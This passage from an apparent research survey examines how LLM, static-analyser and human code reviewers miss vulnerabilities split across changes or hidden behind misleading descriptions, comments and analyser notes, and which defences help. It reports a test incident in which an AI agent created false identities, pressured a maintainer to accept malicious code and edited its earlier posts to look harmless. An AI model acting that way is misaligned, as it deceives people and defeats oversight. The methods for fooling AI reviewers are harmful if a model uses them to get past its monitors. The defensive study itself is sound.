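| Reviewer | Evasion rate, diff alone | Evasion rate, whole repository | Evasion rate, diff with pentester instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
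| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

Access to the repository probably helps because these weaknesses depend on how new code interacts with old. Suppose an application normally removes private details from a record before sending it out, and a change fetches the record by a route that skips this step. The diff shows only a harmless-looking line that fetches a record. A reviewer needs the rest of the project to see that the line bypasses a protective step. Access to this program context, in the sense used earlier, cut the evasion rate by roughly half for the Claude and GPT reviewers.

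Gemma did worse when given the repository, approving 71% of the exploitable changes, up from 60% without it. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the surrounding code distracted the small model from the diff. They also argue that leading models gain from context and middling ones do not, but the results for all ten models do not fit this pattern neatly. Kimi K2.6 improved by 14 points, about as much as GPT 5.4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by less than 4 and Gemini 3 Flash did not improve at all.

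Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest evasion rate of the ten models when reviewing the diff alone, at 9.5%. It may be a very good reviewer, or it may reject many changes of every kind. Steinberg and Gal raise the second possibility, but they report a false-positive rate only for Gemma with the pentester instruction, so the low evasion rates of the larger models are hard to judge.

The pentester instruction reduced evasion for all five reviewers, and for all except GPT 5.4 it reduced evasion more than access to the repository did. Steinberg and Gal describe the difference as one of framing, but the instruction also changes the reviewer's task. The ordinary instruction is to judge quality and correctness, while the pentester instruction is to list what the code change affects, try to work out a concrete attack, and reject the change if the reviewer finds one. Some of the benefit may come from this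 procedure, and a reviewer that followed the same steps without playing a hostile role might do as well.

Some of the benefit may also come from how Steinberg and Gal selected the chains. They say they curated the chains against reviewers with the ordinary instruction. Elsewhere in the paper they say the reviewers' verdicts did not influence the selection, and it is difficult to see how both statements can be true. If they favoured chains that ordinary reviewers missed, ordinary reviewers will look worse on this set than on a fresh one, and almost any different instruction will seem to be an improvement. An attacker who knew that the firm used pentester reviews would choose chains that survive those instead. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that they did not test such an attacker.

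The paper recommends using reviewers from different companies because their models miss different things. The GPT models were better at noticing changes that expose data, and the Claude models were better at noticing problems with logins and permissions. According to the paper, one GPT reviewer and one Claude reviewer are enough to catch all 199 chains. But in its opening example, two Claude and two GPT reviewers all approved a chain. Both claims can be true only if the reviewers had different instructions. If the models' errors were independent, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 would both miss about nine chains with the ordinary instruction. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.3 would both miss fewer than one with the pentester instruction, so it is plausible that they caught all 199.

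All these reviewers saw the three changes in one diff. A firm that wants the same benefit has to decide which changes to combine. The diff for the third ticket alone might be very short. Steinberg and Gal did not test a separate defence, which is to use monitors that read the tickets as a series before any code exists.

### The static analyser

The oldest kind of automatic reviewer did less well. Steinberg and Gal ran Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, with its standard public rules on the combined code of every chain. It flagged 87 of the 199, or 43.7%. (The breakdown by type of weakness adds up to 89 of 197, so one of the counts is slightly off.)

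The breakdown fits what one would expect from taint analysis. Semgrep flagged 24 of 35 chains in which untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation, including all three that let an outsider insert commands into a database query. It flagged 21 of 59 chains with weaknesses in the application's logic. It caught one of nine chains that let users gain extra permissions, none of the five with an unsafe password reset, and none of the eight in which an attacker can exploit the moment between a check and the action it guards. These faults are often omissions, so the code contains little for such a tool to detect.

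Even 43.7% may overstate detection, because a chain counts as detected if Semgrep reports any security problem in it. In chains like the paper's opening example, Semgrep tends to flag a suspicious-looking line from the second ticket but not the line from the third that makes the attack possible. A programmer who read the warning might still discover the weakness, or might conclude that the flagged line is safe, which would be correct at the time of the second ticket.

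### False alarms when bad changes are rare

Steinberg and Gal give the most emphasis to the small model, Gemma. With the pentester instruction, it detected 88.4% of the exploitable changes at about a tenth of a cent per review, whereas the larger models cost 18 to 20 cents. To measure false alarms, they had Gemma review 608 pull requests that eight popular open-source projects had accepted during 2025. It rejected 28 (4.6%).

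The practical effect of these two rates depends on how many of a firm's changes are bad. If one in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 changes include 100 bad ones and 99,900 good ones. The reviewer catches about 88 of the bad ones and misses about 12. It also rejects about 4,600 (4.6%) of the good ones. That is about 52 false alarms for each bad change caught, so a rejected change has less than a 2% chance of being bad.

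| Share of changes that are bad | False alarms for each catch | Chance that a rejected change is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 520 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 52 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 68% |

Neither input is exact. The statistical margin on the false-positive rate alone runs from 3.2% to 6.6%, which means 36 to 75 false alarms for each catch if one change in 1,000 is bad. The rate varies even more between projects. Gemma rejected no changes from two of the eight projects and 12% from another. Steinberg and Gal also treat every accepted pull request as safe, so if some of the 28 did contain weaknesses, the true false-positive rate is lower.

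The two rates also come from different kinds of changes. The detection rate comes from Gemma's review of the combined diff of three tickets for a small web application, but the false alarm rate comes from single changes, many of them to mature software libraries. A firm would need both rates for its own code and for changes of the size its reviewers see.

A firm that makes 1,000 changes a month could probably handle 52 false alarms for each catch, because it would get only about 47 rejections, or two each working day, and could send them to a larger model or a person. At the prices in the paper, screening every change with Gemma and having Sonnet 4.6 check the rejections would cost about $9 a month, compared with $180 for having Sonnet review everything. However, Sonnet would never see the changes Gemma approves, so the two models together could catch at most 88.4% of harmful changes.

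Which row of the table applies also depends on what counts as a bad change. Deliberate sabotage through tickets is presumably very rare, so a reviewer looking only for that would belong near the top. But a reviewer given the pentester instruction checks whether somebody could attack the code, whatever the author intended, so finding an accidental weakness also counts as a catch. If agents write insecure features nearly as often as Zhao and colleagues found, firms that rely on agents may be closer to the bottom.

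## Experiments in which the same code comes with a different description

A dishonest contributor writes both the code for a change and its description. To measure how much the description matters, researchers keep the code fixed, vary what they tell a model about it, and count how many of the model's verdicts change. Models' answers vary somewhat between runs, so a few changed verdicts don't show that the description had an effect.

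These experiments draw on three ideas from psychology. A *framing effect* occurs when people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented. *Anchoring* occurs when people's judgments shift toward the first information they see. In a classic experiment, people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a random number. Those who saw 65 guessed 45%, and those who saw 10 guessed 25%. A *halo effect* occurs when a good impression in one respect spreads to unrelated ones, as when military officers rated good-looking soldiers as more intelligent. In code review, framing can come from the wording of the task, anchoring from an earlier verdict, and a halo effect from the author's reputation.

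### A claim that the code is safe

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six models 497 files from real open-source projects. Of these, 247 contained a known vulnerability and 250 were versions from after a vulnerability had been fixed. Each model judged every file under five wordings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One wording was neutral, and the other four suggested, either weakly or strongly, that the file was vulnerable or that it was secure. The strong versions named the type of vulnerability that the file supposedly had or lacked.

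The strong claim of safety had the largest effect:

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral wording | Repaired files flagged, neutral wording | Vulnerable files flagged, strong claim of safety | Repaired files flagged, strong claim of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
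| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Opus 4.5's fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, which is not a statistically significant change.

The columns for repaired files are a reason to distrust the high starting detection rates. Under neutral wording, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the files whose vulnerability developers had already repaired. A reviewer who flagged every file would detect every vulnerability, and GPT-4o-mini came close to doing that, flagging vulnerable files only 0.4 percentage points more often than repaired ones.

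The task is hard because half of the files have more than 700 lines, and more than half of the repairs changed five lines or fewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 of the flags on repaired files by hand and found that 75% were false positives. The rest correctly pointed to a different defect in the file. For Opus 4.5, 23 of the 40 flags checked were correct in this way. The most common cause of a false positive was that the model overlooked a safety check in the file.

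They also compared the models' justifications for correct verdicts with the actual repairs. Under neutral wording, between 46% (Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of these justifications described an unrelated problem. High detection rates under neutral wording may therefore mostly reflect a readiness to flag code.

The strong claim of safety made the two stronger models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, flag fewer vulnerable files, but they did not find fewer of the known vulnerabilities. Under neutral wording, Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files and gave the right reason in 54.0% of those cases, so it found the actual vulnerability in about 52% of the files. Under the strong claim, it flagged 88.8% and gave the right reason in 61.5% of those cases, or about 55% of the files. Sonnet 4.5 found the actual vulnerability in about 41% of the files under neutral wording and 44% under the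 strong claim, although its detection rate fell by 22 points. One possible reason is that the strong claim hinted at what to look for by naming a type of vulnerability, even though it denied that the code had it. GPT-4o-mini did find fewer vulnerabilities, correctly identifying 8 of 247 under the strong claim.

### Reputation, stakes and earlier verdicts

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested the three effects separately on eight models, with code in C/C++, Java and Python. For each effect, the researchers wrote reassuring and alarming texts, in two versions. For example, one text attributed the code to an experienced security engineer, and its counterpart to a new junior developer. Another pair said that the code had passed or failed an earlier check. A third stressed either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed vulnerability.

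If D is the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags, its susceptibility to an effect is

|D(alarming text) − D(reassuring text)| / D(neutral text).

The average over the eight models was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect.

These averages don't measure the share of vulnerabilities that a dishonest author could hide, because they compare a reassuring text with an alarming one that no attacker would write. They also leave out the direction of the change. GPT 5.2 flagged fewer vulnerable functions when the text said that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable than when it said that the analysis had found the code safe. The author's security credentials seemed to have no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only because 12 verdicts changed in one direction and 15 in the other.

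The defender controls part of the framing effect, because the firm that runs the reviewer decides how to word the task. Asking the models to identify violations of secure coding guidelines, instead of asking neutrally whether the code was safe, raised detection by 16 points, a gain like the one from telling reviewers to look for attacks. A contributor can also influence the review by writing about the cost of delays, which lowered detection on C/C++ code to an average of 25 points below the neutral rate.

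However, false positives rose almost as much. Shahriar and colleagues could measure both rates because the C/C++ functions came in 435 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and a harmless counterpart. Across 48 comparisons, each additional percentage point of detection came with 0.994 points of false positives. In the most extreme case, when the author was described as a newcomer instead of a long-standing contributor, Llama 3.3's flagging rate rose by 46 points for vulnerable functions and 45 points for harmless ones.

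*Precision*, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, therefore stayed almost flat, between 0.49 and 0.55. Half the functions in the set were vulnerable, so flagging at random would give 0.5. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the descriptions change how readily a model calls code vulnerable but don't make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning and partly caused the low precision.

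It is debatable whether all of this is bias. Shahriar and colleagues consider whether the models were using such information sensibly, since a failed check is a reason to read code more closely. They reply that closer reading would not produce more accusations against harmless functions. That reply is incomplete, because a sensible reviewer who learns that code has failed a check should also need less further evidence before flagging it, which raises detection and false positives together. If the reviewer can hardly tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones, the two will rise by about the same amount. The parallel rise is therefore better evidence that the models discriminate poorly than that they judge irrationally.

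Most of the open models reacted more strongly to an author's reputation for efficient code than to security credentials, which is harder to justify because efficiency has little to do with security. The models also invented problems. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when they were attributed to a security expert, and it identified the actual vulnerability in just two.

Whether the models' trust is reasonable matters less when the author is dishonest. An earlier report that found no problems would be good evidence, but a dishonest author can claim that one exists when it doesn't.

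### False reports from a static analyser

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested notes from a static analyser, which, unlike a reputation, make claims that a model can check against the code. A note might say that the program makes sure a number is not negative before using it, and cite the line. They ran 16,572 audits, using eleven model configurations and 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C/C++ functions.

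They compared false notes with true notes about the same operations. This improves on comparing a note with no note, because the mere presence of a note might direct attention to part of the code. A false assurance was a claim that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, and a false alarm was a claim that a repaired function lacked that check. Reading the function was enough to refute either claim.

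False assurances reduced detection. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances, and four of seven other models lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly, and with deepseek-chat they raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao explain that a false alarm prompts the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

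To compare the two effects, Liu and Gao measure how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true note)].

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. A would be zero if models followed both kinds of false note equally. For deepseek-chat, A is roughly 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. The mean A for the seven other models was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

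A model that already flags nearly everything can move little further towards "vulnerable", which can inflate A, and Liu and Gao acknowledge that the size of A depends on this. But this limit cannot explain why false alarms made deepseek-chat flag fewer repaired functions than true notes did. In the experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, by contrast, a bare earlier verdict of "vulnerable" made most models flag more. The results may differ because a bare verdict, unlike a specific alarm, doesn't point to a place in the code where the model could check the claim and refute it.

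An assurance also identifies a place to check, but a model that accepts the assurance has no reason to look there. Firms that feed the output of static analysers to a language model may worry most about false alarms, although the tools' guarantees are more likely to mislead the model. Giving the models every true note raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance.

### Two studies of false comments

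An author can also put false assurances in the code's comments. Two studies from 2026 tested this and seem to contradict each other.

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and gave them to eight models with and without misleading comments. The study included 14,012 evaluations, counting tests of defences. In the main comparison, the comments' effect on detection ranged from a 4-point fall to a 5-point rise, and none of the changes was statistically significant. More elaborate comments were no better at misleading the models.

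In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested four vulnerability detectors built on language models, using code with 125 cases in which a program could crash by using an empty memory reference. Comments falsely claiming that the code was safe, adapted to each detector, overturned 91% to 100% of each detector's correct detections.

Adaptation accounts for much of the difference. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru used one fixed comment, it overturned only 2.6% to 17.3% of the detections. Thornton used only fixed comments and names the lack of an adaptive attacker as a limitation.

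The two studies also measure the effect of comments differently. Thornton reports the net change in detections, while Wu and Nita-Rotaru count only the losses. With misleading comments, Llama 3.3 missed 12 vulnerabilities in Thornton's set that it had detected without them, but detected 11 that it had missed. That is a net loss of one point by Thornton's measure, and a loss of 12 of 72 detections, or 17%, by Wu and Nita-Rotaru's. Their measure gives losses of between 1% and 23% across Thornton's eight models, so the studies hardly disagree about fixed comments. Many of these changes are probably due to chance, since the gains nearly match the losses.

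Chance may also account for some of the 91% to 100% of detections overturned, because a detection counts as overturned if any one of up to 60 comments succeeds. A detector with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a piece of code on each independent attempt would have about a 95% chance of clearing it at least once in 60 attempts. But repetition does not explain the whole result, because a single tailored comment changed the verdict on the first attempt in 15% to 37% of cases, depending on the comment's style.

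The vulnerabilities differ too. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and ordinary static analysers could detect every flaw in them. Whether a memory reference can be empty often depends on code elsewhere in the project, so a comment about that code is hard to refute. This fits Shahriar and colleagues' finding that an author's reputation had about twice the effect for vulnerabilities that require reasoning as for those with a recognisable pattern.

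Neither study establishes how reliable these reviewers are. Thornton's test could not have confirmed a small effect, since even five lost detections in 100, with no gains, would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Thornton also counted a vulnerability as detected whenever the answer contained a suitable keyword, so an answer that repeated a comment denying the vulnerability could count as a detection. A check of 14 answers found one such case. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested only vulnerable code, so they did not measure how often the detectors flag safe code. Their detectors run on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small specialised models, and the results may not hold for stronger models.

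Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar contrast between fixed and adapted text when they tested real review tools. Blunt claims can backfire, but descriptions refined against a copy of the reviewer passed in 32 of 33 cases.

### Removing the description or telling the model to ignore it

The most direct defence is to remove the author's explanations before the reviewer sees the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the same 33 changes, each of which undid an earlier security repair in a real project. Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed the changes. Both tools can read the description, the comments and the commit message, a short note saved with the change.

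| What the defender removed | Changes still accepted by Claude Code, of 17 | Changes still accepted by CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description alone stopped only half of the 32 successful changes. Removing all three restored detection of every change that had passed because of the persuasion. The remaining four had also passed with a plain description that made no argument. Three of these passed because of a fault in CodeRabbit's system, and the tool rejected them once Alexopoulos and colleagues simulated a fix.

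This defence restores the reviewer's unaided performance, which was unusually high here because the projects' histories contained the original repairs, and the tools could discover that a change was undoing one. A new vulnerability would have no earlier repair to find. All 33 changes were harmful, so the trial did not measure how many honest changes the tools would reject without their descriptions.

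Leaving the text in place and telling the model to ignore it did not reliably help. Wu and Nita-Rotaru instructed four detectors to treat comments as untrusted and judge only the code. Adapted comments still overturned at least 94% of detections in three of them, but in the fourth the rate fell from 96% to 42%. Shahriar and colleagues report that standard instructions of this kind also failed against their attack. Liu and Gao found an instruction that seemed to raise accuracy by 18 points when the code came with false assurances, but the gain disappeared on new data.

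The detectors' written reasoning suggests why. They often acknowledged that the comment was untrusted and cited the instruction, but two of them later restated the comment as established fact. An instruction may help more against fixed comments. Thornton counted 14 cases in which a model missed a vulnerability only when the misleading comments were present, and 4 when the instructions also said to distrust comments, but these numbers are small.

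Splitting the review into separate calls worked better than adding instructions, though not in every case. Wu and Nita-Rotaru had each detector analyse the code without comments in one call, then gave it that analysis with the commented code in another. This stopped every attack on one detector and about half of the attacks on two others. On the fourth, in which several models debate the verdict, 96% of attacks still succeeded because later stages could overrule the first analysis. Liu and Gao checked each of the analyser's claims against the code in a separate call, then showed the model which claims were false. On new data, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. A second model's gain was half as large and could be due to chance.

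Wu and Nita-Rotaru got their best figures by having another model remove only the comments it could not confirm from the visible code. Fewer than 3% of the misleading comments passed this filter. But they tested it on comments written to deceive the detector and did not let the attacker adapt to the filter, so the figure is not comparable with the others. Such a filter will also remove accurate comments about code in other files unless it can read those files.

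### The cost of reviewing without a description

Without a description, a reviewer cannot check whether the code does what its author says. In the trials by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code accepted one of the harmful changes when it came with a plain description, but rejected it when a misleading description claimed that it added a protection, because the code removed that protection. A reviewer who doesn't know that a change was supposed to add a permission check is also less likely to notice that the check is missing.

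The evidence that comments help models is weaker. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject removing all comments, citing earlier work in which comments improved detection. Thornton also advises against it, because the model DeepSeek Chat had a detection rate of 93% on code with misleading comments and 89% on code that had never had comments. That difference was not statistically significant when Thornton tested it as an effect of the comments, so it is hardly firm evidence that removing them does harm.

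A firm can keep most of the benefit of the description by first reviewing the code without it. One review covers the code alone and records any concerns, and a second compares the code with the description. The second review may add concerns, but it may remove one only if the reviewer confirms the author's explanation in the program itself. Thornton tested a simple version that reviewed each program with and without comments and kept every problem found in either review. It detected 96.1% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 93.2% when the comments were removed. It also doubles the cost and can only increase the number of false positives, which Thornton did not measure.

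A reviewer who sees only the code of the office program from the introduction would report that it uploads the user's contacts every time it starts, without notice. If the program is described as a "nightly backup", comparing the code with the description exposes a contradiction that neither shows alone. The comparison does not help if the description is "backs up contacts at every start", because that matches what the code does.

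## What human reviewers catch and miss

Human reviewers often miss security flaws even when a single diff contains everything needed to spot them. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) provides good evidence of this from an online experiment. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of new code for managing employees' holidays, without telling them that the study was about security.

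Each developer saw code with one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random. In one version, the program put user input directly into a database command, so an attacker could add commands of their own. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one.

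Of the 80 developers who saw the SQL injection, 52 (65%) reported it. Of the 66 who saw the unchecked number, only 14 (21%) did. The paper describes the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that is a ratio of odds, and the detection rate was about three times as high. Both flaws have the same root cause. Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, because developers recognise an attack through a database but would have to work out the attack on the unchecked number for themselves. A weakness built from several ordinary changes is more like the unchecked number, because it seldom matches a familiar pattern.

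Braz and colleagues then told the developers that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 never found the flaw, and 45 of them had the version with the unchecked number. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to test whether people were paying attention, and some of these developers mistook it for the vulnerability. Overall, though, developers who found the bug were not significantly more likely to miss the vulnerability.

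### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

The warning came after a first review, so some of the gain may be due to a second look. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided this problem by giving different people different instructions from the start. They asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of user-registration code with two vulnerabilities. The code wrote passwords and email addresses to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

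| Instructions | Developers | Found the leaked passwords | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review it for security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A short request to look for security problems greatly improved detection, much as the pentester instruction did for model reviewers. The paper's summary describes detection as eight times as probable with the request, but this figure is again a ratio of odds. The detection rate roughly tripled for the outdated algorithm and rose about fifteenfold for the leaked passwords, though the second figure depends on the single developer who found the passwords without the request.

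The checklists added no significant benefit, even when every item was relevant to the code, though with about 40 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest one. The developers' own explanations suggest why a list would not help much. Those who missed the outdated algorithm mostly said they didn't know enough, and a reminder to check the algorithm doesn't help someone who believes MD5 is safe.

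Developers succeeded only if they pointed out the actual flaw, so the gain reflects more than a greater readiness to complain. Neither experiment included a harmless version of the code, so it is unknown whether false positives also rose. The participants were volunteers, and fewer than a third of the people who opened the 2022 study finished it. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, where mistakes have consequences, or less careful when they have ten other changes to read that day.

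### One diff at a time

Neither experiment tested splitting, since one diff always contained the whole problem. The detection rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for a weakness spread across several diffs.

Some participants' explanations show how this could go wrong. One developer who missed the outdated algorithm had expected that it "could be configured in another part of the software". Another assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Three reviewers, each checking one of three related changes, could all reasonably make assumptions like these.

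Combining related changes into one diff would let the reviewer see how they connect, but would also give the reviewer more to read. Braz and colleagues warn that their 2021 results may not hold for large changes, or for changes that address several issues, because these demand more of the reviewer's attention. An experiment could test whether seeing the connections outweighs the extra load by showing one group of developers three related changes on separate days and another group the same changes in one diff.

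### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested reviewers who had not agreed to take part. Under false identities, they sent patches (small changes to existing code) to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The patches, which the researchers called "hypocrite commits", looked like repairs but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021) quotes a timeline that gives the date.

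The University of Minnesota researchers submitted five patches, according to their summary as reported by LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Four contained vulnerabilities, and maintainers, the people who decide what enters the project, rejected all four on their own initiative, according to the Desde Linux blog post *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* also reports that none of the buggy code reached the main version of the kernel.

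Maintainers rejected all four patches, which is a good result, but four is too few to estimate how often such patches evade review. Maintainers who missed half of all such patches would still catch four in a row about one time in sixteen.

In April 2021, senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the community to stop accepting patches from the University of Minnesota and to review its earlier contributions. LWN reports that the Linux Foundation and its technical advisory board demanded the withdrawal of the research paper and a full account of the flawed patches. In the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the researchers apologised for the extra work they had caused and called the project "inappropriately designed".

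The objection is that the researchers deceived people without consent and used up their time. But they faced a difficulty, because reviewers behave differently when they know about a test, as the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues showed. Researchers could ask a project's leaders for permission, keep the individual reviewers uninformed, and have one of the leaders make sure that no flawed patch gets in. This would answer much of the objection, but not all of it.

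The audit that followed covered 435 changes, by Desde Linux's count. Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches* reports that it led to reversals and repairs for version 5.13 of the kernel. So the review process that stopped the deliberate flaws had earlier accepted other patches from the university that needed correction. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* distinguishes intentionally from unintentionally buggy patches, and the board had already judged that the most recent patches seemed to be in good faith. A reviewer who reads only the code may be unable to tell intentional bugs from unintentional ones, and the difference matters little for the kernel's safety.

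The audit also shows a limit of searching a project's history by author. The university pointed out that the board's list lacked one email address, from which a visiting student had sent four patches. That was an oversight among people who were cooperating, whereas an attacker with several accounts would have good reason to hide that they belong to the same person.

### A backdoor outside the code that reviewers read

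XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools found on many Linux systems. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden code that gives an attacker a way in. The backdoor threatened SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. The malicious code came from the account of a contributor who had earned the project's trust over several years.

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the harmful code was in two compressed files disguised as test files. Reviewers seldom open such files, and they can't read compressed data in a diff. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that another portion existed only in the archives the project published for download, so anyone who inspected the public repository saw nothing wrong. The contributor had split the backdoor between two places,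 and building the program from a published archive combined the parts.

Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor after noticing over some weeks that SSH logins used a lot of processor time and that a tool for detecting memory errors reported problems. He first suspected Debian, which distributed the version he was using, and then traced the cause to XZ itself. Meanwhile, the contributor had adjusted the harmful code and described the changes on mailing lists as "fixes". *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Delalande, 2024) quotes Freund's argument that, given these messages, the contributor was probably directly involved, and that an intruder on the contributor's computer was a less likely explanation.

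More careful reading of ordinary diffs would have helped little here. A better check would be to compare each published archive with the source code that reviewers had seen and investigate any differences. Watching the program run did expose the backdoor, but only about a month after the first bad release, and partly by luck, since Freund might not have looked if the backdoor had used less processor time.

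### An agent with several false identities

In July 2026 an AI agent proposed malicious code to a maintainer during a test by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks, with open internet access and with the developers' classifiers against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

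In the most serious case, an agent tried to solve its test by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. Elsewhere in the incident, a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment.

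Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but in some runs a faulty task description implied that no solution existed within the rules. AISI is also uncertain how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Reviewers are usually right to trust a change more when several independent people vouch for it, but an attacker can exploit this habit with false identities. Three messages written by the same person are worth no more than a single unverified claim, and software can open accounts and write such messages faster than a person can. The maintainer's safest response is to treat all such support as stated context and review the code itself.

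AISI says that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Its figures can't be used to estimate how often that vigilance is enough, because the 122 runs measure how often agents misbehaved in one unusual test, and only a very small number of malicious changes reached a maintainer.

The way such cases become public also makes it hard to estimate how often review fails. The Minnesota researchers described their own patches, AISI had records of its own agents, and Freund happened to investigate a slow login. Backdoors that nobody has noticed are missing from the record, so a short list of known failures is weak evidence that failures are rare.

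### More code for each reviewer

Careful review takes time, and AI tools are increasing the amount of code that needs it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

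| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

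The percentages understate the growth in code with no human review because the company was also producing more pull requests. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, while the total rose to 3.1 times its starting level. If these figures share the same starting period, the number with no human review grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99 for every 100 pull requests at the start. Pull requests also became larger, with the median rising from 35 to 61 lines.

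Reviewers did not check AI-written code less closely than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as others to get a human review. After the mandate, they also received about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar results for 224 organisations. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting by contributor removed the gap. Human comments per line fell for all kinds of pull request.

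Review can be even lighter in open-source projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A malicious newcomer to such a project might not need to spend years earning trust.

With less time per change, reviewers are likely to miss more security flaws. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, developers who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the leaked passwords, and those interrupted for longer were less likely to. Neither review time nor interruptions made a significant difference to whether developers found the outdated algorithm, because finding it depends on knowing that the algorithm is outdated.

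### Why steady revert rates are weak evidence

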